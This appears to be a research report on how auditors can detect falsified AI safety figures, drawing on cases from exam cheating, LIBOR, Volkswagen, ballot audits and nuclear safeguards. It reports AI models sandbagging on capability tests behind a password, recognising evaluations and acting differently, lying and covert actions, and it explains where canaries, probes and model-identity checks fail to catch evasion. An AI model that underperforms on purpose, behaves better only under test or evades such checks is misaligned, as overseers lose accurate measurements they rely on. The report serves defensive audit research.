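Unpublished results make the tests more sensitive but harder to interpret. When Elliott and colleagues made significant results ten times as likely to be published as others, the best test had more than 99% power in every row of the table, even when researchers reported their smallest p-value. But the test was detecting the missing studies as well as the p-hacking, and p-values alone can't separate the two. An auditor who finds too many favourable safety results would have the same difficulty if developers don't publish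 their poor ones.

*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) compared eight tests in simulations based on real medical trials. Only the projection test had meaningful power to detect p-hacking while keeping false alarms at the intended rate. The six tests from Elliott and colleagues had little power in these simulations. The paper notes that Kudrin has since proposed three more tests that performed well in other simulations, but nobody had yet compared them with the projection test.

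### Improbable answers in Chicago classrooms

Results for individual questions contain more evidence than a total score. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) used such results to look for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' exam answers in Chicago's public schools. The data included every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly standardised test from 1993 to 2000.

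One sign of cheating was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils who have really learned something keep much of the gain, whereas a gain from altered answers disappears. The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted each pupil's answers from past scores and background, then looked for four departures from what they expected:

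- a block of identical answers that many pupils were unlikely to have given by chance
- answers that were unusually similar across the whole class
- a few questions on which the answers were much more similar than on the rest
- pupils who got easy questions wrong and hard ones right

The last of these is the idea behind the person-fit test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to AI models.

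Either sign can appear in an honest class, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would show both by chance and counted the excess. In the simplest version of their model, the minimum number of cheating classes is

classes with both signs − N × S × A

where N is the number of classes, S is the share with large score swings among classes with ordinary answers, and A is the share with unusual answers among classes with ordinary scores. If S and A are both 5%, about 25 classes in 10,000 should show both signs by chance. If 125 do, at least 100 probably cheated. This version assumes that the two signs are unrelated in honest classes. For the real data, Jacob and Levitt allowed for a relationship, which they estimated from classes unlikely to have cheated.

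They found evidence of cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4 to 5% of the total, and considered this a minimum. To test the method, they altered answer sheets themselves. It missed many cases of moderate cheating, especially when they avoided changing long blocks of answers. It is also unlikely to catch a teacher who only gives pupils extra time.

In spring 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose about 120 classes for a second exam (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they relied on current and past scores and the pattern of answers. They chose two groups of suspect classes, one with large gains and unusual answers and the other with unusual answers alone. For comparison, they chose classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and a random group. They also added four classes because of anonymous tips, none of which would have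 been selected on the statistical signs.

Three to four weeks after the first exam, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version and kept the answer sheets under close guard. Scores dropped sharply in the suspected classes, while classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept almost all of their gains. The random group also kept its gains. A class with an unusually high score may partly have been lucky, which would make its score fall on a second exam. But if luck explained the drop in the suspected classes, the other classes with large gains should have dropped too.

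The school system opened investigations into 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. The retest supports the suspicions, but it can't show how many cheating classes the method missed, because it left out nearly all of the city's other classes.

To copy this approach, an auditor of AI figures would need results for each test item from many models. Even then, a developer could avoid detection by changing a few scattered entries. If it relabelled a random 20 of the 60 successful attacks on its model as failures, the remaining 40 would look much like the results of a slightly safer model.

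### LIBOR

LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate calculated from the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. In May 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks were quoting much lower borrowing rates than the cost of insuring their debt against default implied. It suggested that the banks might be understating their rates to avoid looking desperate for cash, but said its analysis didn't prove they were lying.

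In *Libor manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012) examined this question using statistical screens they had first circulated in August 2008. Two of them later wrote in Competition Policy International's *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* that the screens had identified several unexpected patterns. Nobody could check those patterns by retesting, the way Chicago's schools had, because each quote was a bank's own estimate for a particular day.

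Regulators got their evidence of LIBOR manipulation from inside the banks. *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Abrantes-Metz and Sokol, 2012) reports that Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay British and American regulators $453 million for manipulating the rate between 2005 and 2009. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* reproduces emails in which a trader asked the employee who submitted the bank's rates to set the three-month rate as high as possible that day. The employee suggested 5.37%, and the trader replied that 5.36% would do.

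The two rates differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little to stand out in a series of daily quotes. The request was for a higher rate, whereas the newspaper had suspected banks of quoting too low. Barclays tried to move LIBOR in both directions at different times, so some shifts would cancel out in a long-run average.

*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* later examined banks' submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found evidence consistent with banks manipulating the rate both to profit from their own trades and to look creditworthy. The signs were stronger at banks that regulators later punished, and they disappeared at all banks after investigations began in 2010. By the time of that study, the investigations had shown which banks and motives to look for, information that wasn't available for the first screens in 2008.

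## What can an auditor still detect when the audit itself is recognised?

Repeating a test, predicting its result and screening published figures work only if the auditor sees the same behaviour that ordinary users see. If the developer or the model recognises the audit and responds differently, more tests only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. An auditor can still make progress by planting questions with known answers, hiding its queries among many others or looking inside the model. But most experiments with these methods have used systems simpler than language models or shifts larger than one point.

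### Why more tests don't help

Suppose attacks succeed 3.0% of the time for ordinary users but only 2.0% for the auditor. If the reported rate is 2.0%, a re-run of any size will tend to confirm it, and the chance that the auditor flags it stays at the false alarm rate of 5%.

A developer can weaken the audit by recognising only some of the auditor's queries. If it recognises and refuses a third of the attacks, the measured rate falls from 3.0% to the reported 2.0%. If it recognises and refuses only one in six, the measured rate is 2.5%, and the auditor needs about 5,200 attempts instead of 1,400 to distinguish that from the reported rate.

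Sample size matters again once the auditor can compare recognised queries with unrecognised ones. An auditor that ran 3,000 attacks through an official audit account and 3,000 through ordinary accounts would have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gap. However, thousands of attacks are hard to disguise as ordinary use.

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the same problem in emissions testing. Their software detected laboratory test conditions and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The cars would have passed the laboratory test however often it was repeated. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

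### Altered answers and changed behaviour

A developer can alter what the auditor sees without changing its product. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the results. The regulators' searches therefore gave too favourable a picture of the advertisements on Meta's platforms.

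A language model can also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. For example, it may respond more cautiously to scenarios that look artificial. The developer's test and the auditor's re-run would then both give 2.0%. That figure isn't distorted in the sense used here, because the stated method does produce it, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves with users.

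Hiding which queries belong to the audit makes it harder for a developer to alter selected answers, but it leaves the wording of the queries unchanged. A model can still recognise a test from that wording, so this problem needs a different remedy.

### Two changed answers in 400

In their paper on oblivious audits, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how few answers a company has to change to hide a gap between two groups. In their setting, a model approves or rejects people, and the auditor compares the groups' approval rates. A balanced audit of 400 people has 200 in each group, so changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. Hiding a one-point gap therefore takes two changed answers. Unequal groups make this easier, because one change in a group of 40 moves its rate by 2.5 points.

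Canaries, with their known answers, offer some protection. Suppose the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised. Then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If the company changes two of 400 answers and q = 0.8, each canary has a 0.4% chance of exposing it. With five canaries, the chance is about 2%. Reaching an 80% chance would require about 402 canaries, more than the audit contains.

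The formula assumes that the developer is as likely to change a canary as any other answer. An auditor needs far fewer canaries if it picks ones that the developer has a reason to change. In the running example, the developer has to turn 20 of 60 successful attacks into refusals. An auditor that picks canaries at random from all 2,000 attacks needs about 200 for an 80% chance of detection. Six are enough if every canary is an attack known to succeed, because the developer changes one in three of those.

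Six canary attacks are enough only if they always succeed against the public model. If each normally succeeds half the time, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model has been altered. The auditor would have to try each canary about seven times, and count it as a sign of alteration only if every attempt is refused, to keep the chance of a false alarm across all six below 5%. Repeating the same attacks also makes them easier to recognise.

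### Hiding the audit among other queries

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which answers the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on these questions. The company then answers them all and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code computed from all the answers, so that the company can't change them later.

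The auditor then draws a random sample of the company's stored answers and collects them through private information retrieval. To fetch one answer, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company can't read the list, but it can combine the list with its stored answers and return an encrypted result that only the auditor can decrypt.

A larger set doesn't by itself make canaries more effective. In a candidate set of 2,000 people, with 1,000 in each group, removing a one-point gap requires changing 10 answers. That is 0.5% of the total, the same share as two in 400.

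The added protection comes from sampling noise, because the company doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will draw and so has to remove more than one point to be confident of passing. The researchers' formula gives 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing, and an auditor using five canaries would then catch the company 37% of the time. That formula is cautious, and a normal approximation with approval rates near 50% gives about 84 changes and a 16% chance of detection. A company willing to accept an even chance of failing needs only the original 10 changes.

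The researchers applied their formulas to three real datasets, covering credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its model's gap between groups. The table shows the calculated chance of detection with 50 canaries for three of the seven comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap before any changes | Ordinary audit | Hidden-query audit |
|---|---|---|---|
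| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubled in most of the seven cases, but largely because of how the researchers set up the comparison. In all seven, the margin needed for an 80% chance of passing was larger than the gap the auditor would tolerate. In the calculation, the company therefore removes its whole gap in the hidden-query audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. A company willing to accept a lower chance of passing would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

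Retrieval is fast. Fetching one answer took 28 milliseconds from a database of 128 mebibytes and under four seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The company also has to answer more questions than the auditor uses, twice as many in these calculations. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which may make companies more willing to agree.

Hidden queries don't make the measurement more precise. With 200 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 5 points, so an audit of 400 can't reliably measure a one-point gap even when the company is honest. The company also knows the candidate set and can answer all of it more favourably than it answers users. A developer could easily recognise an audit if the set contained only jailbreaks. Running the model on encrypted questions would prevent this, but Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues consider that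 currently too slow for practical use.

### The value of access inside the model

An auditor who can see a model's internal calculations has another way to detect altered answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much this access helps compared with making more queries.

The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, each trained to sort inputs of five numbers into two classes. In half of the test cases, a simulated developer reported the classifier's real response to the auditor's query. In the other half, the developer reported the response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite answer with similar confidence. A separate program, called a probe, tried to distinguish the real responses from the substituted ones.

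The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen altered answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the query and the final answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had, because either answer is plausible from a model that the auditor doesn't know.

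Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the last hidden layer, the final stage of calculation before that score, added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, probably because it holds more information about which input the classifier received. More queries helped once the probe had some of this access, but only up to about 100 per model.

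These gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is too low to reveal a small distortion. If the probe's suspicion scores are normally distributed with the same spread for altered and unaltered answers, a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches about 17% of altered answers. In the running example, it would flag three or four of the 20 altered answers along with 99 of the 1,980 unaltered ones. Counting the flags wouldn't help either, because the alterations would add only two or three to a total that typically varies by about 10 through chance.

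The results may not carry over to language models, which are far more complex than classifiers trained on small synthetic datasets. The contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which makes the probes look better than they typically were. The simulated developer passed on genuine internal data from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that forging data from many layers is harder than changing one answer, but they did not test a developer that tried to forge it.

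Access mattered much less when the answers were honest. In a separate experiment that measured fairness gaps, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries lowered the average error by 4 to 10 points when the probe was fairly large, while more access lowered it by only 1 to 3. An auditor should therefore ask for more queries if it trusts the answers and more access if it doubts them.

### Detecting lies

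Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect when a language model was lying. They used recorded replies from four open models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. For some replies, the model had been told to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Replies alone gave an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 recorded conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without it. With the layer, 3,000 conversations gave 0.98.

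The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the type of lie used in training and 0.67 for other types. The probes for two models did no better than chance on one of those other types, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure than it does in neutral conditions. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original instruction. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

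### Checking which model answers

A company can also route the auditor's queries to a different model instead of altering individual answers. An auditor can check for this without internal access if it has a trusted connection to the model that should be answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents such a check, called IRIS, for gateways, which are services that pass users' requests on to models from many companies. The paper cites a survey of unofficial gateways in which about 46% of connections failed a test of the model's identity. One connection sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

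IRIS prompts a model for random digits or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, for example towards certain digits. A classifier learns these biases from the trusted connection and from likely substitutes, then checks whether the answers from the suspect connection fit the advertised model.

If a company diverts only a share ε of queries, most answers come from the right model and reveal nothing. The cost of detection then depends on how often the substitute gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives. If it does so with probability t, an auditor that wants to miss the diversion with probability of at most β needs about

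ln(1/β) / (εt)

queries. With β at 20% and t at 50%, that is about 11 queries when the company diverts 30% of traffic and 107 when it diverts 3%. In tests on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Separating honest from diverted connections took roughly 8 queries when 40% were diverted, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%.

If the two models' answers overlap more, the auditor has to compare frequencies instead of looking for telltale answers. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/ε², as it does in an ordinary re-run. The version of IRIS used in the main test also needs this many queries, but it controls false alarms better. With 80 queries, it caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. At that rate of growth, detecting a 3% diversion with the same power would take about 8,000 queries.

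The 85% figure covers the 218 of 272 model pairs whose answers differed enough for the method to work. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models. A developer that wanted to mislead an auditor would probably use a close relative of its own model, such as a more cautious version.

An auditor could adapt IRIS by using the model it received for testing as the reference and comparing the public version against it. To lower an attack success rate from 3.0% to 2.0% by diverting queries at random, a developer would have to send a third of them to a model that resists every attack. IRIS might detect that with about 80 harmless requests for random digits, far fewer than the 1,400 attacks needed to measure the rate itself. But if the developer diverts only queries that look like attacks, the requests for random digits will reach the usual model and IRIS will not detect the diversion.

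A flag does not always mean deception. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model, and IRIS could distinguish the two providers in 14 of the pairs. They attribute this to technical differences, such as how much each provider had rounded the model's internal numbers to save memory.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an auditing game in which one team trained some models to do worse on dangerous-capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that a second team couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones, even though each underperforming model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test.

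Methods that relied on the models' answers failed because the first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model. Probes of the models' internal activity worked better, but they raised false alarms because the first team had given some honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The most effective method was to train a suspect model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored every underperforming model to its full ability, but it also improved some honest ones, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed. That matters to an auditor checking whether a reported score was honest, though it may not matter to one who only wants a safe upper estimate of what a model can do.

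The researchers state that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates. The results also come from models trained directly to underperform, and a model that reasons its way to the same behaviour might be easier or harder to catch. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that the promising methods need more access than outside testers often get.

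### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell that they are being tested, even when nobody has trained them to underperform. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes of internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Auditors without access to a model's internal activity usually look for statements like "this is probably a test" in its written reasoning. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

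Recognition biases a figure only if it changes what the model does. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time when a model thinks it is being tested and 4% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test attacks as tests but suspects a test in only 10% of real attacks, the test gives a rate of 1.6% and real use gives 3.7%. In general,

bias = (share recognised in tests − share suspected in use) × (success rate when unaware − success rate when aware)

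Both differences have to be large for the bias to matter, and the second can be negative. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences.

Early evidence suggested that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the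 improvement may therefore have been limited to tests, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says that growing awareness of tests may have affected the results.

A later OpenAI study found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

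The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected warnings only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its rates were wrong.

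Other results suggest that the effect depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In an experiment that an auditor could copy, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which models often cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

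By the usual formula, detecting a drop from 34% to 7% takes about 25 runs with the sentence and 25 without, whereas detecting a drop from 57% to 53% takes about 1,900 of each. If the rate doesn't change, the auditor still can't be sure that recognising a test has no effect on the model's behaviour, because the model may have recognised the task as a test even without the sentence.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Unlike an auditor, they knew what behaviour to expect, because they had trained it in.

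Without such access, the auditor can make its tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing a new model by having it continue real conversations from earlier use. Models suspected a test about as often in these conversations as in actual use, which would bring the first difference in the bias formula close to zero. But outside auditors don't normally have a developer's conversations, and if the developer chooses which ones to share, it can choose favourable ones.

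Auditors also have to make their tests more realistic as models improve. OpenAI warns that tests which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that a small inconsistency in a simulated tool's output can be enough to reveal a test. Apollo Research has already cited test recognition as one reason it could not properly assess an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as Ivanov noted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

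## Does checking the developer's records take fewer samples than repeating the tests?

An auditor can find the one-point distortion in the running example by rescoring about 150 of the developer's stored responses, whereas re-running the tests takes at least 1,400 new attempts. Rescoring also requires no queries to the model, so the developer has no audit traffic to recognise. But the smaller sample depends on accurate rescoring and on a complete set of records that nobody can change once the auditor has chosen a sample. If honest graders disagree on even 2% of responses, most of the reduction in sample size disappears.

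### Finding one false entry

If a fraction d of the records in a large set contain a false entry, the chance that a random sample of n records includes no false entries is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, an auditor needs to sample 299 records if d is 1% and 598 if d is 0.5%. For an 80% chance, the standard used here for re-runs, the sample sizes are 161 and 322.

Halving the distortion doubles the sample needed for a record check but roughly quadruples the sample needed for a re-run. An auditor who re-runs the test has to tell two noisy averages apart, while one who checks records only has to find a false entry. Noise in the developer's original test doesn't affect a record check, because the two scores being compared are for the same responses. It also doesn't matter whether those responses come from related scenarios, as long as the auditor draws individual records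 at random.

The table shows the samples needed for 80% power when the developer reports 2.0% and the auditor's rescoring is perfect.

| Shift in points | Records to rescore | Fresh attempts against a fixed claim | Fresh attempts on each side, two equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 322 | 5,200 | 10,900 |
| 0.25 | 643 | 20,200 | 41,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,609 | 123,000 | 248,000 |

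In the running example, the 40 recorded successes are genuine and all 20 false entries are among the 1,960 recorded failures, so the auditor should sample only the failures. If k of N records are false, the chance that a sample of n misses all of them is about (1 − n/N)^k. With 20 false entries in 1,960, the auditor has an 80% chance of finding at least one after checking about 150 records and a 95% chance after about 270. Very small distortions of a small test take more checking. A distortion of 0.1 percentage points in 2,000 records amounts to two false entries, and the auditor would have to rescore 1,106 records for an 80% chance of finding at least one.

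Finding a false entry doesn't show how large the distortion is. If one of 299 sampled records is false, the Wilson interval for the share of false entries runs from 0.06% to 1.9%. A clean sample is more useful, since finding no false entries in 299 records rules out a one-percentage-point distortion of this kind with 95% confidence.

### When honest graders disagree

Suppose that rescoring disagrees with the developer's scores on 2% of records even when the developer has changed nothing. A sample of 150 would then contain about three disagreements, so a single disagreement is no reason to flag the figure.

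The auditor can still test whether disagreements in one direction are more common than in the other. Two graders who are equally accurate and equally strict disagree equally often in each direction, whatever the true success rate. Without distortion, the auditor would therefore score 1% of all records as successes that the developer scored as failures, and another 1% as failures that the developer scored as successes. A one-point distortion raises the first share to 2%, which changes the split from 50/50 to 67/33. Detecting that split takes about 54 disagreements, by the formula used earlier for figures near a limit. The graders now disagree on 3% of records, so the auditor has to rescore about 1,800 of the developer's 2,000 records to find that many.

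A half-point distortion changes the split only to 60/40. Detecting it takes 153 disagreements, or about 6,100 records, more than three times as many as for a full point. The record check therefore no longer scales favourably, and it needs more cases than a re-run against a fixed claim. Having fewer disagreements reduces the number of records needed, but even with disagreements at 0.5%, detecting a one-point shift takes roughly 900 records.

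Record checks still need far fewer samples than re-runs for figures near 50%, such as many capability scores. The noise in a record check depends on how often the graders disagree, rather than on the success rate as in a re-run. At a rate of 50%, detecting a one-point shift takes 30,900 attempts on each side in a re-run, while a record check still takes about 1,800 records if graders disagree on 2% of them.

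The best way to reduce disagreement is to run the same version of the developer's grader on the stored responses. If that grader always gives the same verdict on the same text, any difference means the recorded score is false, and 150 records are enough again. If the grader is a person or an AI model whose verdicts vary, the auditor can ask a panel to review the few disputed records. The panel has to decide whether the stated method could have produced the developer's score, not how its members would have scored the response. Without this review, disagreements that mostly go in one direction might only mean that the auditor's grader is stricter.

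### What the records leave out

Even perfect rescoring detects only false entries. It can't reveal discarded runs, a favourable choice of method or a model that behaved differently under test, because in all three cases every stored entry is true.

In financial auditing, *AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, separates sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which doesn't. An auditor can check every transaction and still miss a serious error. The standard gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts they owe according to a company's books, which can't reveal debts that the company never recorded.

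To find discarded runs, the auditor needs a list of runs that doesn't come from the developer's records. If the developer did 2,500 runs and kept 2,000, a random sample of 14 from that list would include at least one run with no matching record 95% of the time.

A record check also relies on the stored responses being unaltered. If a developer replaced the model's response to a successful attack with a refusal and scored the attack as a failure, rescoring would not reveal the change, however many records the auditor checked.

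### Comparing ballots with machine records

Election officials also choose between drawing a fresh sample and checking existing records. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes both approaches. In a ballot-polling audit, auditors draw paper ballots at random until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. In a comparison audit, they check each ballot they draw against the voting system's record of that ballot. Either audit continues to a full hand count if the evidence stays too weak. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner actually lost.

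The burden of proof is the reverse of the one in the audits described so far, which treat a reported figure as sound until the evidence against it is strong. Here the auditors keep working until they have ruled out a wrong result. With a risk limit of 10% and no errors in the records, the expected samples are:

| Margin of victory | Ballots in a poll | Ballots in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (55% to 45%) | 480 | 48 |
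| 4 points (52% to 48%) | 3,860 | 120 |

Narrowing the margin from 10 points to 4 multiplies the poll's sample size by eight and the comparison's by only 2.5. The comparison needs 4.8/m ballots, where m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast. The reasoning for false entries gives nearly the same number. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so a voting system that reported the wrong winner by a margin of m must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. The chance that n draws include none of the misread ballots is (1 − m/2)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when n is about 4.6/m.

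Honest mistakes also make these audits longer. At a 4-point margin, auditors need 35 more ballots for each one the system counted for the winner that contains no valid vote, and 175 more for each one that was really a vote for the loser.

The gap in sample size between the methods is widest in close contests. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates polling samples for Florida's 2016 presidential contest, which had a margin of 1.24%. The older BRAVO method would need 96,608 draws for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, and the paper's improved method would need 46,563. Lindeman and Stark's formula gives about 390 ballots for a comparison audit with the same margin and a 10% risk limit.

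This reduction in sample size requires a record of each ballot. Stark (2023) estimates that a comparison audit of a presidential election in California, with a 5% risk limit, would need to check about 70 ballots if auditors compared individual ballots, but about 26,700 if they compared whole batches. An AI auditor should similarly sample individual responses rather than take every response to a chosen scenario.

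An audit in Merced County, California, shows how auditors can meet the other conditions. The auditors had a record of how software had read each of the 7,120 ballots in the November 2011 election. They posted these records on a website before the audit so that anyone could check that the records didn't change. The four people present then each supplied two digits of the number that started the random selection. The auditors drew 198 ballots, and all matched the software's records, which confirmed the winners of two contests at a 10% risk limit.

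Elections also have evidence that the voting system didn't create, because voters mark the paper themselves, whereas an AI developer produces both the response and its score. Even in elections, someone has to confirm that the paper is intact. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes separate compliance audits for this, which check things like physical security and logs of who handled the ballots.

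Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that election auditors need an independent count of the ballots in each batch, and that errors in this count about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. In their model of large states with moderate margins, this counting takes 95 to 99% of the total audit time. They propose estimating each batch's size by weighing or measuring the stack, comparing the estimates with the voting system's counts, and counting a random sample of batches by hand. For a comparison audit in California at a 3% margin, this cuts the modelled time by a factor of about 438.

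An AI auditor could use computing bills in the same way. Even if the auditor could estimate the number of attempts from the bills only to within 10%, they would catch a developer that made 2,500 attempts and reported 2,000.

Fuller and colleagues also propose drawing a physical ballot and looking up its record by the number printed on it. If several ballots share a number, they can all match one genuine record, and auditors will never see the false records for ballots that don't exist, so they have to check for repeated numbers. An AI auditor who starts from server logs and looks for the matching test records would need the same check, but could find attempts that the developer left out.

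### Sampling by value in financial audits

Financial auditors plan their samples around the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error they are willing to accept in an account. In monetary-unit sampling, they select individual cents and check the entry that contains each one. A larger entry is therefore more likely to be checked, in proportion to the error it could contain.

HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, a software company's help page, works through an example in which customers owe about $46.4 million. The auditor wants to detect a misstatement of 3%, or about $1.39 million, and expects errors of about 1%. The software calculates a sample of 219 customers, chosen by selecting one cent in every 21,140,918. This method always includes any debt above $211,409 and gives a debt a tenth of that size a 10% chance of selection. If the sample contained no errors, about 100 selected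 cents would be enough to rule out a 3% misstatement with 95% confidence. Expecting some errors makes the sample larger, as does expecting honest disagreement between graders.

Every attempt counts equally towards an attack success rate, so simple random sampling is enough. If some tests carry more weight in a safety metric, for instance because the harm would be more severe, the auditor should draw records in proportion to that weight.

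### Large, partial and small-bias falsification in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Plant operators declare how much material each item in a store contains, and inspectors measure a sample of the items. An operator could secretly divert material by emptying a few items, taking part of the contents of more, or taking a little from very many. Inspectors call these gross, partial and bias defects, and need a different instrument to detect each.

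Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical items and the operator removes as much material as ten of them contain:

| How the operator takes the material | Items to draw for a 95% chance of including an altered one | What the instrument must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Empties 10 items | About 260 | Missing contents |
| Takes half of 20 items | About 140 | A loss of 50% |
| Takes 1% of every item | 1 | A loss of 1% |

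When an operator spreads a diversion of nuclear material over more items, inspectors are more likely to sample an altered item but less likely to recognise it. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA bases its sampling plans on the probability of finding at least one defective item. The IAEA assumes there are enough defective items to supply a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that could make a bomb. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (2017) adds that these plans treat all items as holding the same amount. If the amounts differ, the number of items an operator must empty varies, and so does the sample size inspectors need.

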